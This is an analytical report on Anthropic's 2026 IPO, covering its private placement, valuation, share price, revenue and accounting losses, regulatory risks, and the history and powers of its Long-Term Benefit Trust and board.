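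Most of the buyers also sell to Anthropic, so they had reasons to invest besides the shares themselves. Broadcom is the clearest case. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom has arranged to help finance Anthropic's rent through $42 billion of notes at 9% interest. An investment of $1 billion is small beside rent of $125 billion, and could make sense for Broadcom even if the shares did poorly.

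Nearly half of the $26 billion placement was money that Anthropic might have received later anyway, although it no longer has to meet conditions to get it. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found that Google's purchase halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could still request from Google under an earlier agreement. AMD's $2.5 billion counts towards its commitment to buy $5 billion of stock as it delivers its chips. Nvidia had also agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion. If its purchase fulfils that agreement, as Cape Fear Advisors suspect, companies had already promised 87% of the placement.

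Amazon took no part in the placement. Some older notes it held converted into 292.8 million Class N shares at the listing, but this raised no new money because Amazon had already paid for the notes.

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the placement together, after roughly $0.6 billion in fees. According to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after 30 September 2026, so the net proceeds would cover those and leave about $46 billion. Its commitments over all years came to roughly $900 billion.

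The table below ranks the three IPOs. The valuations are the hardest figures to compare, because companies do not all count shares the same way.

| Measure | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic offering | Anthropic, $81.3 billion | SpaceX, $75.0 billion | Aramco, $25.6 billion |
| With the over-allotment option | Anthropic, $93.5 billion | SpaceX, $86.25 billion ($85.7 billion by its own statement) | Aramco, $29.4 billion |
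| With the option, in late-2026 dollars | Anthropic, $93.5 billion | SpaceX, about $87 billion | Aramco, about $38 billion |
| IPO money that went to the company, before fees | Anthropic, $91.6 billion | SpaceX, about $86 billion | Aramco, nothing |
| Including Anthropic's private placement (not an IPO measure) | Anthropic, $119.5 billion | SpaceX, $86.25 billion | Aramco, $29.4 billion |
| Valuation at the offer price | SpaceX, $1.77 trillion | Aramco, $1.7 trillion | Anthropic, $1.5 trillion |

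## What was Anthropic worth, and on what figures?

At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December 2026, making the company worth about $2.2 trillion on the same share count. Most of the very large losses in Anthropic's accounts come from an accounting rule about convertible notes. Apart from that, the business was close to breaking even, so the share price depends mainly on how fast revenue grows and how much of it is spent on computing.

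### From $965 billion to $1.5 trillion

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its private round in May 2026. Bloomberg Law noted that this figure includes the $65 billion they put in, so they valued the company at $900 billion before the investment. The round put Anthropic's valuation above OpenAI's for the first time.

The $2 trillion figure was circulating by 14 August, a week before the New York Times story, but by late October expectations had fallen to $1.5 trillion, the valuation at which Anthropic eventually sold its shares.

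About $118 billion of the increase since May is cash raised in the IPO and the private placement. Excluding that cash, the valuation rose from $965 billion to about $1.38 trillion, or 43%, in six months.

Dividing $1.5 trillion by $83 gives a fully diluted count of about 18.1 billion shares, which is approximate because the $1.5 trillion is rounded. The public bought 1.127 billion shares in the IPO, about 6% of the total. Adding the private placement brings the portion of the company sold to about 8%.

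News reports since the listing often use a smaller share count. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) put the company's market capitalisation at $1.58 trillion on 3 December, which implies about 13.1 billion shares at $121.04 each. Market capitalisation normally covers only existing shares, so the missing 5 billion are presumably mostly staff options and other promised shares, perhaps along with some unlisted stock.

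The shares rose 46%, but comparing $1.5 trillion in November with $1.58 trillion in December makes it look as if they barely moved, because the two figures use different share counts. On the smaller count, Anthropic was worth about $1.08 trillion at the offer price. The choice of count also affects rankings. MarketWatch placed Anthropic just below Meta, which was worth $1.63 trillion, but Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was well above that.

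### The share price since the listing

The valuations below use the fully diluted count of 18.1 billion shares throughout.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, day's high | $114.99 | $2.1 trillion |
| 19 November, close | just over $97 | $1.8 trillion |
| 24 November, day's low | $75.61 | $1.4 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.5 trillion |
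| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion |
| 4 December, day's high | $124.17 | $2.2 trillion |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. in New York | $114.44 | $2.1 trillion |

Anthropic listed on 19 November, when the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows because of worries about AI, as Stan reported. The next morning its shares were down 6% before the exchange opened, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), and the fall soon passed 10%. But *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Cathie Wood's investment firm ARK had bought $90.8 million of the stock.

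The wider market does not explain all of the fall, because on 23 November shares in companies that supply AI infrastructure rose sharply while Anthropic's slid. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, looked for the reason in the prospectus, the company's governance and the supply of shares. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reported that the shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the offer price, after touching $75.61.

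The shares then rose for six straight sessions, gaining nearly 50% and adding about $700 billion to the fully diluted valuation. Anthropic had not yet published its first quarterly results as a listed company, so investors had little new information about its finances to justify the rise. With most of the stock still held by insiders and early investors, a fairly small amount of buying or selling can move the price a lot.

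After the close on 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares regardless of price. Nasdaq's fast-track rule requires only 15 days of trading, so some investors may have bought in anticipation. But AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) noted that SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the index in July.

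The next morning Anthropic's shares reached a new high of $124.17, then quickly fell. At 9:47 in New York they were at $114.44, down 5.45% on the day, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

### How much revenue were investors paying for?

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By late July it was reportedly over $65 billion.

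Reported revenue is what the company earned in a completed period under accounting rules. It was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Reported revenue and run-rate agree fairly well when they cover the same months. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* pointed out that four quarters at the second-quarter rate come to $46 billion, close to the run-rate Anthropic gave in May.

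A run-rate is still the weaker figure, because it assumes that a good month will repeat eleven times and each company can choose how to calculate it. The Next Web warned that Anthropic's and OpenAI's run-rates may therefore not be comparable.

Cloud sales complicate both measures. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company keeps part of the payment. If the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic might book $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross), or $80 of revenue (net). The profit is the same, but the gross method makes revenue look larger and the valuation look like a smaller multiple of it. Futurum Group considered the choice of method one of the main questions for the S-1 to settle.

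The table shows how much the choice of revenue figure matters.

| Valuation | Revenue figure | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (May) | Run-rate in May: $47 billion | 21 |
| $965 billion (May) | Reported, 12 months to March: about $8.9 billion | 108 |
| $1.5 trillion (18 November) | Third quarter times four: $67 billion | 22 |
| $1.5 trillion (18 November) | Reported, 12 months to September: about $35 billion | 43 |
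| $2.2 trillion (3 December) | Third quarter times four: $67 billion | 33 |

(The 12-month totals are estimates. The second one allows about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025.)

Excluding the new cash, the valuation rose by 43% between May and November. Revenue rose by the same proportion, from a run-rate of $47 billion to $67 billion at the third-quarter rate. IPO investors therefore paid about the same for each dollar of current revenue as the private investors had in May. The shares look much cheaper in November than in May relative to reported revenue only because the earlier 12-month total included many months when Anthropic was far smaller.

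Other things equal, paying the same multiple for a company that is growing more slowly is a worse deal. Revenue rose by about 145% between the first and second quarters, and by 45% between the second and third. Most of the third quarter's growth may also have come early. If the run-rate had already passed $65 billion in late July, an average of $67 billion for the quarter implies little growth in August and September. This inference is rough, because the two figures may not be calculated in the same way, but it helps to explain why investors wanted to see October's revenue before they bought.

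### Why did Anthropic report such large losses?

Anthropic's net loss was almost $42 billion in 2025 and $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, describes the second figure as one of the largest half-year losses any company has reported. The sources of that loss can be traced from Nolan's account of the S-1.

| First half of 2026 | Amount |
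|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Costs of running the business | about −$17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | −$0.7 billion |
| Higher value of convertible notes | −$72.4 billion |
| Other items (the remainder) | about −$7.6 billion |
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion |

Anthropic's operating loss, the amount it lost by doing business, was only $693 million. Nearly all the rest of its loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

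Suppose a company borrows $100 million and gives the lender the right to take 10 million shares instead of repayment, when the shares are worth $10 each. If the share price rises to $30, the lender's right is worth $300 million. A company that carries the loan at its current value must then raise the debt it reports from $100 million to $300 million and record the $200 million difference as a loss.

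| Stage (invented company) | Share price | Value of the note | Effect on profit | Cash paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company issues the note | $10 | $100 million | None | None |
| End of first year | $30 | $300 million | $200 million loss | None |
| End of second year | $25 | $250 million | $50 million gain | None |
| Lender takes the shares | $25 | No note left | None | None |

The better the company does, the larger its reported loss. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears from the accounts even though the company has repaid none of it.

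The notes do cost the other shareholders, because the lender in the example ends up with $250 million of stock for $100 million and everyone else owns a smaller part of the company. But a fully diluted valuation already counts the lender's shares, so an investor who uses one and also marks Anthropic down for its $72.4 billion charge is deducting the same cost twice.

Most of the 2025 loss probably has the same explanation. Anthropic's operating loss was $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025, and its revenue for the full year was only $4.6 billion, so its operating loss for the year was probably far below $42 billion. Anthropic lost about another $23 billion in the third quarter of 2026, bringing its reported loss for the first nine months of that year to $104 billion.

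OpenAI's accounts show the same effect. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion and its net loss was $60.4 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors attributed the gap of about $40 billion to revaluations of this kind. The companies still differ greatly, since OpenAI's operating loss alone exceeded its revenue of $13.1 billion.

Anthropic's charges should shrink now that it has listed. Mowshowitz regarded the notes as effectively converted by October, and some became shares at the IPO. The fourth-quarter accounts could still include one more large charge or gain for the weeks before conversion.

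### Operating profit and cash

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out the shares it gives to staff and its non-cash donations to charity. On that basis the company made $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, about 10% of revenue. The adjustment improves the result by $2.3 billion, turning a small loss into a profit. Shares given to staff use no cash, but they dilute other shareholders, so there is a good case for treating them as a cost.

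The adjusted margin rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, then fell to 11% in the third. The adjusted profit was about $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $1.8 billion in the third. Revenue grew by more than $5 billion between those quarters, but costs rose by about 60%, so the adjusted profit fell.

Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier.

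Sources disagree about how much cash Anthropic held before the IPO. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) gives $112.4 billion, while Mowshowitz gives $131 billion. One figure may include short-term investments that the other leaves out, or they may refer to different dates. In either case, the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales would bring its cash to well over $200 billion, so it was in no danger of running out of money soon.

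### The case for the price

The main argument for the price is growth. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. If growth continues at even a fraction of that rate, a price that is a high multiple of today's revenue can become an ordinary multiple within a few years.

Webull's *Anthropic's IPO* reported that investors expected annualised revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion by December, which would make a $2 trillion valuation roughly 20 times revenue. Anthropic could reach the bottom of that range if revenue grew by 45% again in the fourth quarter. Shares in the software company Palantir and the cloud company Nebius had traded at about 55 times sales during the year, but this comparison is less convincing because those shares could equally have been overpriced.

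Computing also became cheaper relative to sales. It cost Anthropic 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, and the company told investors to expect 56 cents in the second. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, estimated that second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 44%. That is exactly what remains after 56 cents of computing costs, so PitchBook may well have relied on the same guidance, in which case its estimate isn't independent confirmation.

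Mowshowitz thought growth was probably picking up again in the fourth quarter. He attributed the third-quarter slowdown to a weak period for Anthropic's models, some of which users disliked, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, a better model could reverse the slowdown. He reads the prospectus as containing a more ambitious plan for growth, in which Anthropic's AI does more and more of the work of building its successors.

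Three brokerage firms published favourable price targets within days of the listing. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, identified one as Canaccord, whose target implies a fully diluted valuation of about $2.4 trillion. American rules bar the banks that sell an IPO from publishing research on it for the first ten days, so these firms were presumably not among Anthropic's underwriters and earned no fee from the sale. ARK's Wood was also optimistic, saying "We're climbing a wall of worry" on the second day of trading.

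### The case against the price

Other companies worth trillions make far more money than Anthropic. In August, Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's proposed $2 trillion valuation with the profits of the largest of these companies. The table shows three of them, along with Anthropic at its offer price.

| Company | Valuation | Annual revenue | Annual net profit | Valuation ÷ revenue | Valuation ÷ profit |
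|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over $5 trillion | $216 billion | $120 billion | 23 | 42 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.55 trillion | $403 billion | $132 billion | 11 | 34 |
| Apple | $4.49 trillion | $416 billion | $112 billion | 11 | 40 |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion (third quarter times four) | Net loss | 22 | None |

Anthropic and Nvidia have similar valuations relative to revenue, but Nvidia keeps more than half its revenue as profit. To justify $1.5 trillion at the multiples of profit in the table, Anthropic would need to earn roughly $36 billion to $44 billion a year. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was equivalent to about $7 billion a year, before tax and the cost of staff shares.

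PitchBook calculated that the earlier valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that revenue, Anthropic would have to grow by about 50% to 65% a year from its third-quarter level. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, which is a crude assumption, the price of $1.5 trillion would require revenue of $535 billion to $700 billion in 2030, well above what Apple or Alphabet takes in now.

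The valuation is also very sensitive to gross margin. PitchBook estimated that with a margin below 35%, Anthropic's fair value would be 70% to 81% lower, or about $180 billion to $290 billion on the May valuation. The margin could easily fall from 44% to 35% at a young company whose costs have just grown faster than its sales. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* had warned in June that computing costs could squeeze a thin margin.

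Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, which is about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 is slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. The company could pay that from its cash, but not for many years, and the prospectus says that "our losses will continue". Anthropic is in effect betting that demand will keep rising, and so is a shareholder who buys at this price.

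**Dependence on a few companies.** Nolan reported that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies are also Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders, and they sell competing AI services. Their shares give them a reason to treat Anthropic well, but they could still raise their prices or steer customers towards their own models. OpenAI's accounts suggest a similar dependence. Cape Fear Advisors found that close to half of all OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, which is also one of its largest investors.

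Anthropic may also lose revenue from customers who break its usage policies. It estimated that customers it later found to be doing so brought in 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or around $2 billion of the $33 billion in revenue over nine months.

**Competition.** OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). This could be good news for Anthropic if customers were moving to Claude, but it could also mean that businesses are spending less on AI than the industry had planned for. Investors seem to have taken the second view on 4 December, when shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI suppliers fell sharply, although Nvidia also had other problems that day.

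Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, took a position between the two camps, telling the Guardian that the listing was a critical step in reassuring the market about AI, but "really just the beginning". AAP pointed out that Anthropic is the first company on the stock market whose main business is AI models, so investors have few public accounts to judge it by and no close equivalent to compare it with.

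The price would be easier to justify if margins had kept improving in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue can support a very high valuation if it keeps growing quickly, but the company must also earn much more on each sale, which leaves little room for a bad year. Its market value has so far moved by hundreds of billions of dollars with no new accounts to explain it, so the share price's rise to $121 is weak evidence that the optimists are right.

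### Government action

The US government can take Anthropic's products off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. The article describes the government's approach as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order on early access to new models disclaims any licensing requirement.

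The withdrawal's effect on sales is hard to see in the quarterly figures. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though the models were unavailable for most of its last three weeks. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when the models were available again. Some customers may have moved to rivals during the withdrawal and stayed there, but weaker models and stronger competition could explain the slowdown equally well.

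A longer withdrawal would be much more serious, because Anthropic would still owe money for the computing it had reserved. The risk also grows with the company's success, because customers will pay most for the most capable models, which governments are also most likely to restrict.

The dispute with the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is a different kind of risk. In March it led the government to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A company with this label can lose other business as well as its own government contracts, because military contractors may have to stop using its products in their defence work. Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the quarter after the label, so the immediate damage was evidently small compared with demand elsewhere. The legal fight was still going on when Anthropic filed its S-1, and the filing lists it among the risks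 to the business.

Pressure may also come from Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers in 2027. In October Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, according to Stan. The letter does not bind Anthropic, but an investor who values the company on its 2030 revenue has to allow for new laws that could pass before then.

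## How did the Long-Term Benefit Trust work before the listing?

Before the listing, the Trust's main power over Anthropic was its right to elect directors. It gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024 but was slow to use it, and in early October 2026 it had chosen only three of the six serving directors. Shareholders could override the Trust with a large enough vote. The agreement that contains the Trust's rules was still secret.

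### Why Anthropic created the Trust

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for neglecting their duties. Directors often receive part of their pay in shares. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that these arrangements push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

Customers, staff and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining with the company, but the general public can't, even though the company's decisions may affect it. Economists call effects on outsiders, such as pollution, externalities. Anthropic expected AI to have exceptionally large externalities, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, as well as great benefits to health. It also thought laws had not kept up with the technology.

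Being a PBC solved only part of this problem, because a PBC's directors can weigh the public's interests but the public can't elect or remove them. Suppose Anthropic's directors delayed a profitable model by six months to run more safety tests. They would be within their rights, but shareholders who elected every director could replace them with a board that would release the model at once. Anthropic therefore had people with no financial stake in the company elect most of the directors.

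Anthropic expected the Trust to get involved in rare, high-stakes decisions, not everyday business. The company gave the example of making sure that its leaders test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting a fast release above everything else.

The Trust began as a plan for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the 2021 documents for Anthropic's Series A, its first large funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic and its lawyers used the intervening time to rework the plan. Three of those lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, later explained the result in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

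### The design of 2023

In a trust, trustees hold property that they must use for someone else's benefit. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows, so its trustees serve a stated purpose rather than a particular group of people. The purpose mirrors the company's own and requires the trustees to use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. They therefore have to strike much the same balance as the directors, and presumably could not favour safety without regard to the cost to shareholders.

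The Trust owns Anthropic's Class T stock, which has almost no financial value but gives it the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic created this stock by amending its charter, the public document that sets out a company's share classes and basic rules. At the same time, it created a board seat for investors in its 2023 funding round and later rounds.

The Trust has seats for five trustees. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* that they hold no Anthropic shares, get none of its profits and are paid only for their time. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen new members themselves, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues compared this to how a non-profit hospital's directors choose their successors.

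Trustees serve one-year terms, so the other trustees decide each year whether to keep them. The lawyers saw this as accountability, but a majority could also use it to quickly drop a colleague who disagreed with them.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must notify the Trust before certain major actions, such as a transfer of most of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable AI model.

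Anthropic phased in the Trust's power over the board, partly so it could correct mistakes in an experimental structure. It also thought a young company works best with few people involved in its governance, and that outside checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow.

| From | Seats the Trust could fill | What the Trust did |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1 of 5 | Elected Jay Kreps; Anthropic announced this in May 2024 |
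| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Elected Reed Hastings in May 2025 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Had still elected only two directors in late 2025 |
| By October 2026 | 4 of 7 | Had three directors serving and one seat vacant |

The Trust was late to elect directors at every stage. Anthropic had planned the first election for September 2023, but it did not announce Kreps until about eight months later. In late 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, it had still chosen only a minority of the directors. The charter set no deadlines, and finding a good candidate and resolving conflicts of interest can take months. That could explain the delay in the first appointment, but it explains a gap of more than a year less well.

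### The board in October 2026

The blogger loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had elected each director as of 7 October, less than three weeks before Anthropic published its S-1.

| Director | Background | Who elected them |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president | Common shareholders |
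| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | Investors with voting preferred shares |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, held the seat until May 2026 | The Trust |

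(Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but none of the other groups had a seat left to fill.)

After Kreps resigned, the Trust's directors were only three of the six serving directors, so they could no longer outvote the others. In a tie, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a second vote unless he had a conflict of interest. On most questions he could therefore have won with the support of his sister and Razavi. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would still have left him in office.

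The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling Kreps's seat, but five months after Kreps left it had not. It can have held that majority for only a few months, because it had elected just two of the five directors in late 2025 and Kreps resigned in May. There is no public evidence that the board ever split between the Trust's directors and the others, or that the vacancy changed a decision. Losing the majority would have mattered most in a serious dispute between Anthropic's management and the Trust's directors, which is the situation Anthropic designed the Trust for.

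### Who were the trustees?

Nine people had served as trustees by the end of October 2026.

| Trustee | Main position when appointed | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
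| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment and former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
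| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

The Trust has not had all five seats filled since December 2023. It had only three trustees at several points, including most of the first half of 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to go public.

Among the early departures, Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an article the blog AI Lab Watch first published in 2024.

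Cuéllar's departure raises a question about trustees' independence. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left after seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees have no financial stake while they serve, but if they can move straight into a senior job at the company, they may have a reason to stay on good terms with its management. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar's conduct as a trustee.

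Stubbs also had earlier dealings with Anthropic. Until the start of October he advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI and helped secure access to Claude and other models for its members (The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026)). This is a much weaker connection than a job at the company, since he was acting for a customer.

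### Expertise in governance or in AI safety?

Christiano was the only trustee whose main work was technical AI safety research, and no later appointee replaced that expertise. The S-1 still describes the Trust as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", the same four fields Anthropic listed in 2023. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

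Anthropic has explained its choice of trustees by pointing to the wide range of AI's effects. It gave national security as the reason for choosing Fontaine, and when Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment, Shah pointed to competition between countries and governments' growing use of AI. Anthropic (2026) presented Bernanke as someone who could help the company anticipate AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Stubbs is the closest to a technical appointment. He uses AI in his research every day and has written about how hard it is to reproduce results when a model can give different answers to the same question, but this is different from studying how to keep a powerful model under control.

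There is a reasonable case for trustees with this kind of background. Their main task is to choose directors, and people who have led large institutions may be better than AI researchers at judging candidates and standing up to a chief executive. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for resources to pay for technical advice.

This argument depends on the trustees knowing when to ask. If Anthropic's management told them that a model was safe to release, a trustee with a background in AI safety would be more likely to notice a missing test or a doubtful assumption. Advisers could help, but there is no public record of the Trust having its own technical staff. Having one or two safety researchers among the five trustees would reduce the problem and still leave most of the seats for people with other experience.

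### How could shareholders override the Trust?

The 2023 design provided three ways to change the Trust or its powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The shareholders could also make a change without the trustees if enough shareholders voted for it.

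Anthropic called this last option a "failsafe" and did not publish the number of votes required. AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in June 2024 and published the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Shareholders could meet either of two thresholds, one for separate votes by three groups and one for a single vote of all voting shares except Class T. Both rose in November 2025.

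| Votes needed to override the Trust | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate votes (all three required)** | | |
| Founders' voting common shares | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred shares | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Or a single vote** | | |
| All voting shares except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

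(Preferred shares are the kind that investors usually receive in private funding rounds.)

Anthropic had said that an override would take "sufficiently large supermajorities". Until November 2025 this was misleading, because the charter required only simple majorities of the three groups.

The public could not calculate who could reach these thresholds, because Anthropic had not published who held its voting shares. To illustrate how the rules worked with an invented example, suppose 100 votes were divided as follows.

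| Holders (invented) | Votes | Needed in separate votes until November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 20 | Just over 10 | 15 |
| Series A investors | 10 | Just over 5 | 5 |
| Other preferred investors | 45 | Just over 22.5 | 33.75 |
| Staff and other shareholders | 25 | None | None |
| Total | 100 | Just over 37.5 | 53.75 |

The founders and investors could have overridden the Trust through separate votes, with less than 38% of all votes at first and about 54% later. But this route always needed the founders' support.

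The single vote was the only way to act without the founders. In the example, everyone else held 80 votes, which was enough when the threshold was 75% but not after it rose to 85% in November 2025. The increase therefore gave these founders a veto. If they had held only 10 votes, the others could have overridden the Trust even at 85%.

A change to the charter also needed the support of at least 75% of the board, or four of five directors, so the Amodeis could block one by voting together. Once the Trust had elected the three directors it was entitled to, a change would have needed the support of at least two of them. The Trust could also have replaced directors it expected to vote against it. The board requirement was probably a stronger protection than the shareholder thresholds, although it may not have covered changes to the trust agreement.

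Amazon and Google, Anthropic's best-known large investors, held no voting shares, so they could not have helped to reach either threshold. AI Lab Watch had mistakenly suggested in 2024 that the two companies might make a supermajority easy to assemble.

### What did the September 2026 amendment change?

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026, while it was preparing for the IPO. According to loops, the new version gave shareholders no way to override the Trust. Class T stock could become ordinary common stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed.

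Shareholders may have kept their power despite the amendment, which looks like a gain for the Trust. The blogger presumed that the trust agreement still allowed a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the Trust. If so, the amendment only made that power harder to see, because the charter is public and the trust agreement was not.

The amendment also removed a clause that had limited what the Trust's directors could do. Under the earlier charter, certain decisions could require approval from either the preferred investors' director or 61% of the serving directors. On a five-person board, the Trust's three directors would have made up only 60%, so they would have needed another director's vote. The decisions were listed in a secret agreement with investors, so it isn't clear whether they included dismissing the chief executive.

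Anthropic also combined the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one share with the same rights. These rules lasted only about two months, because the listing introduced new share classes that let the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

### Was the Trust powerless?

The best-known criticism, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders might be able to remove the Trust's powers whenever the trustees did something they disliked. The threat alone could keep the trustees from acting against shareholders.

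Most of the blog's argument concerned secrecy. Anthropic used the Trust as evidence that it would put safety and the public good ahead of profit, but withheld the trust agreement that outsiders needed to check this claim. The blog saw no good reason to withhold at least the voting thresholds, and inferred that the details would make Anthropic look bad. It proposed that Anthropic publish the agreement or let an independent auditor read it and report on it. It accepted that someone might need the power to step in if the trustees behaved badly, and did not argue that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

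Secrecy is fairly weak evidence of a problem, because companies routinely keep agreements of this kind private and Anthropic may have followed ordinary legal caution. When the blog obtained the charter, it found no major problem and counted this as slightly good news. But the blog was right that the public could not verify Anthropic's description of the Trust. Two years later, the trust agreement was still unpublished, as was a separate voting agreement that, according to loops, might limit the Trust's choice of directors.

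The blog also raised a concern about a rule that lets Anthropic and certain groups of long-term shareholders enforce the trust agreement. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so the law allows the trust agreement to name someone else to enforce it. This power probably matters only if the trustees break the Trust's rules, and the blog's author later became less concerned about it. Still, shareholders have much more reason to sue trustees for neglecting profit than for neglecting the public.

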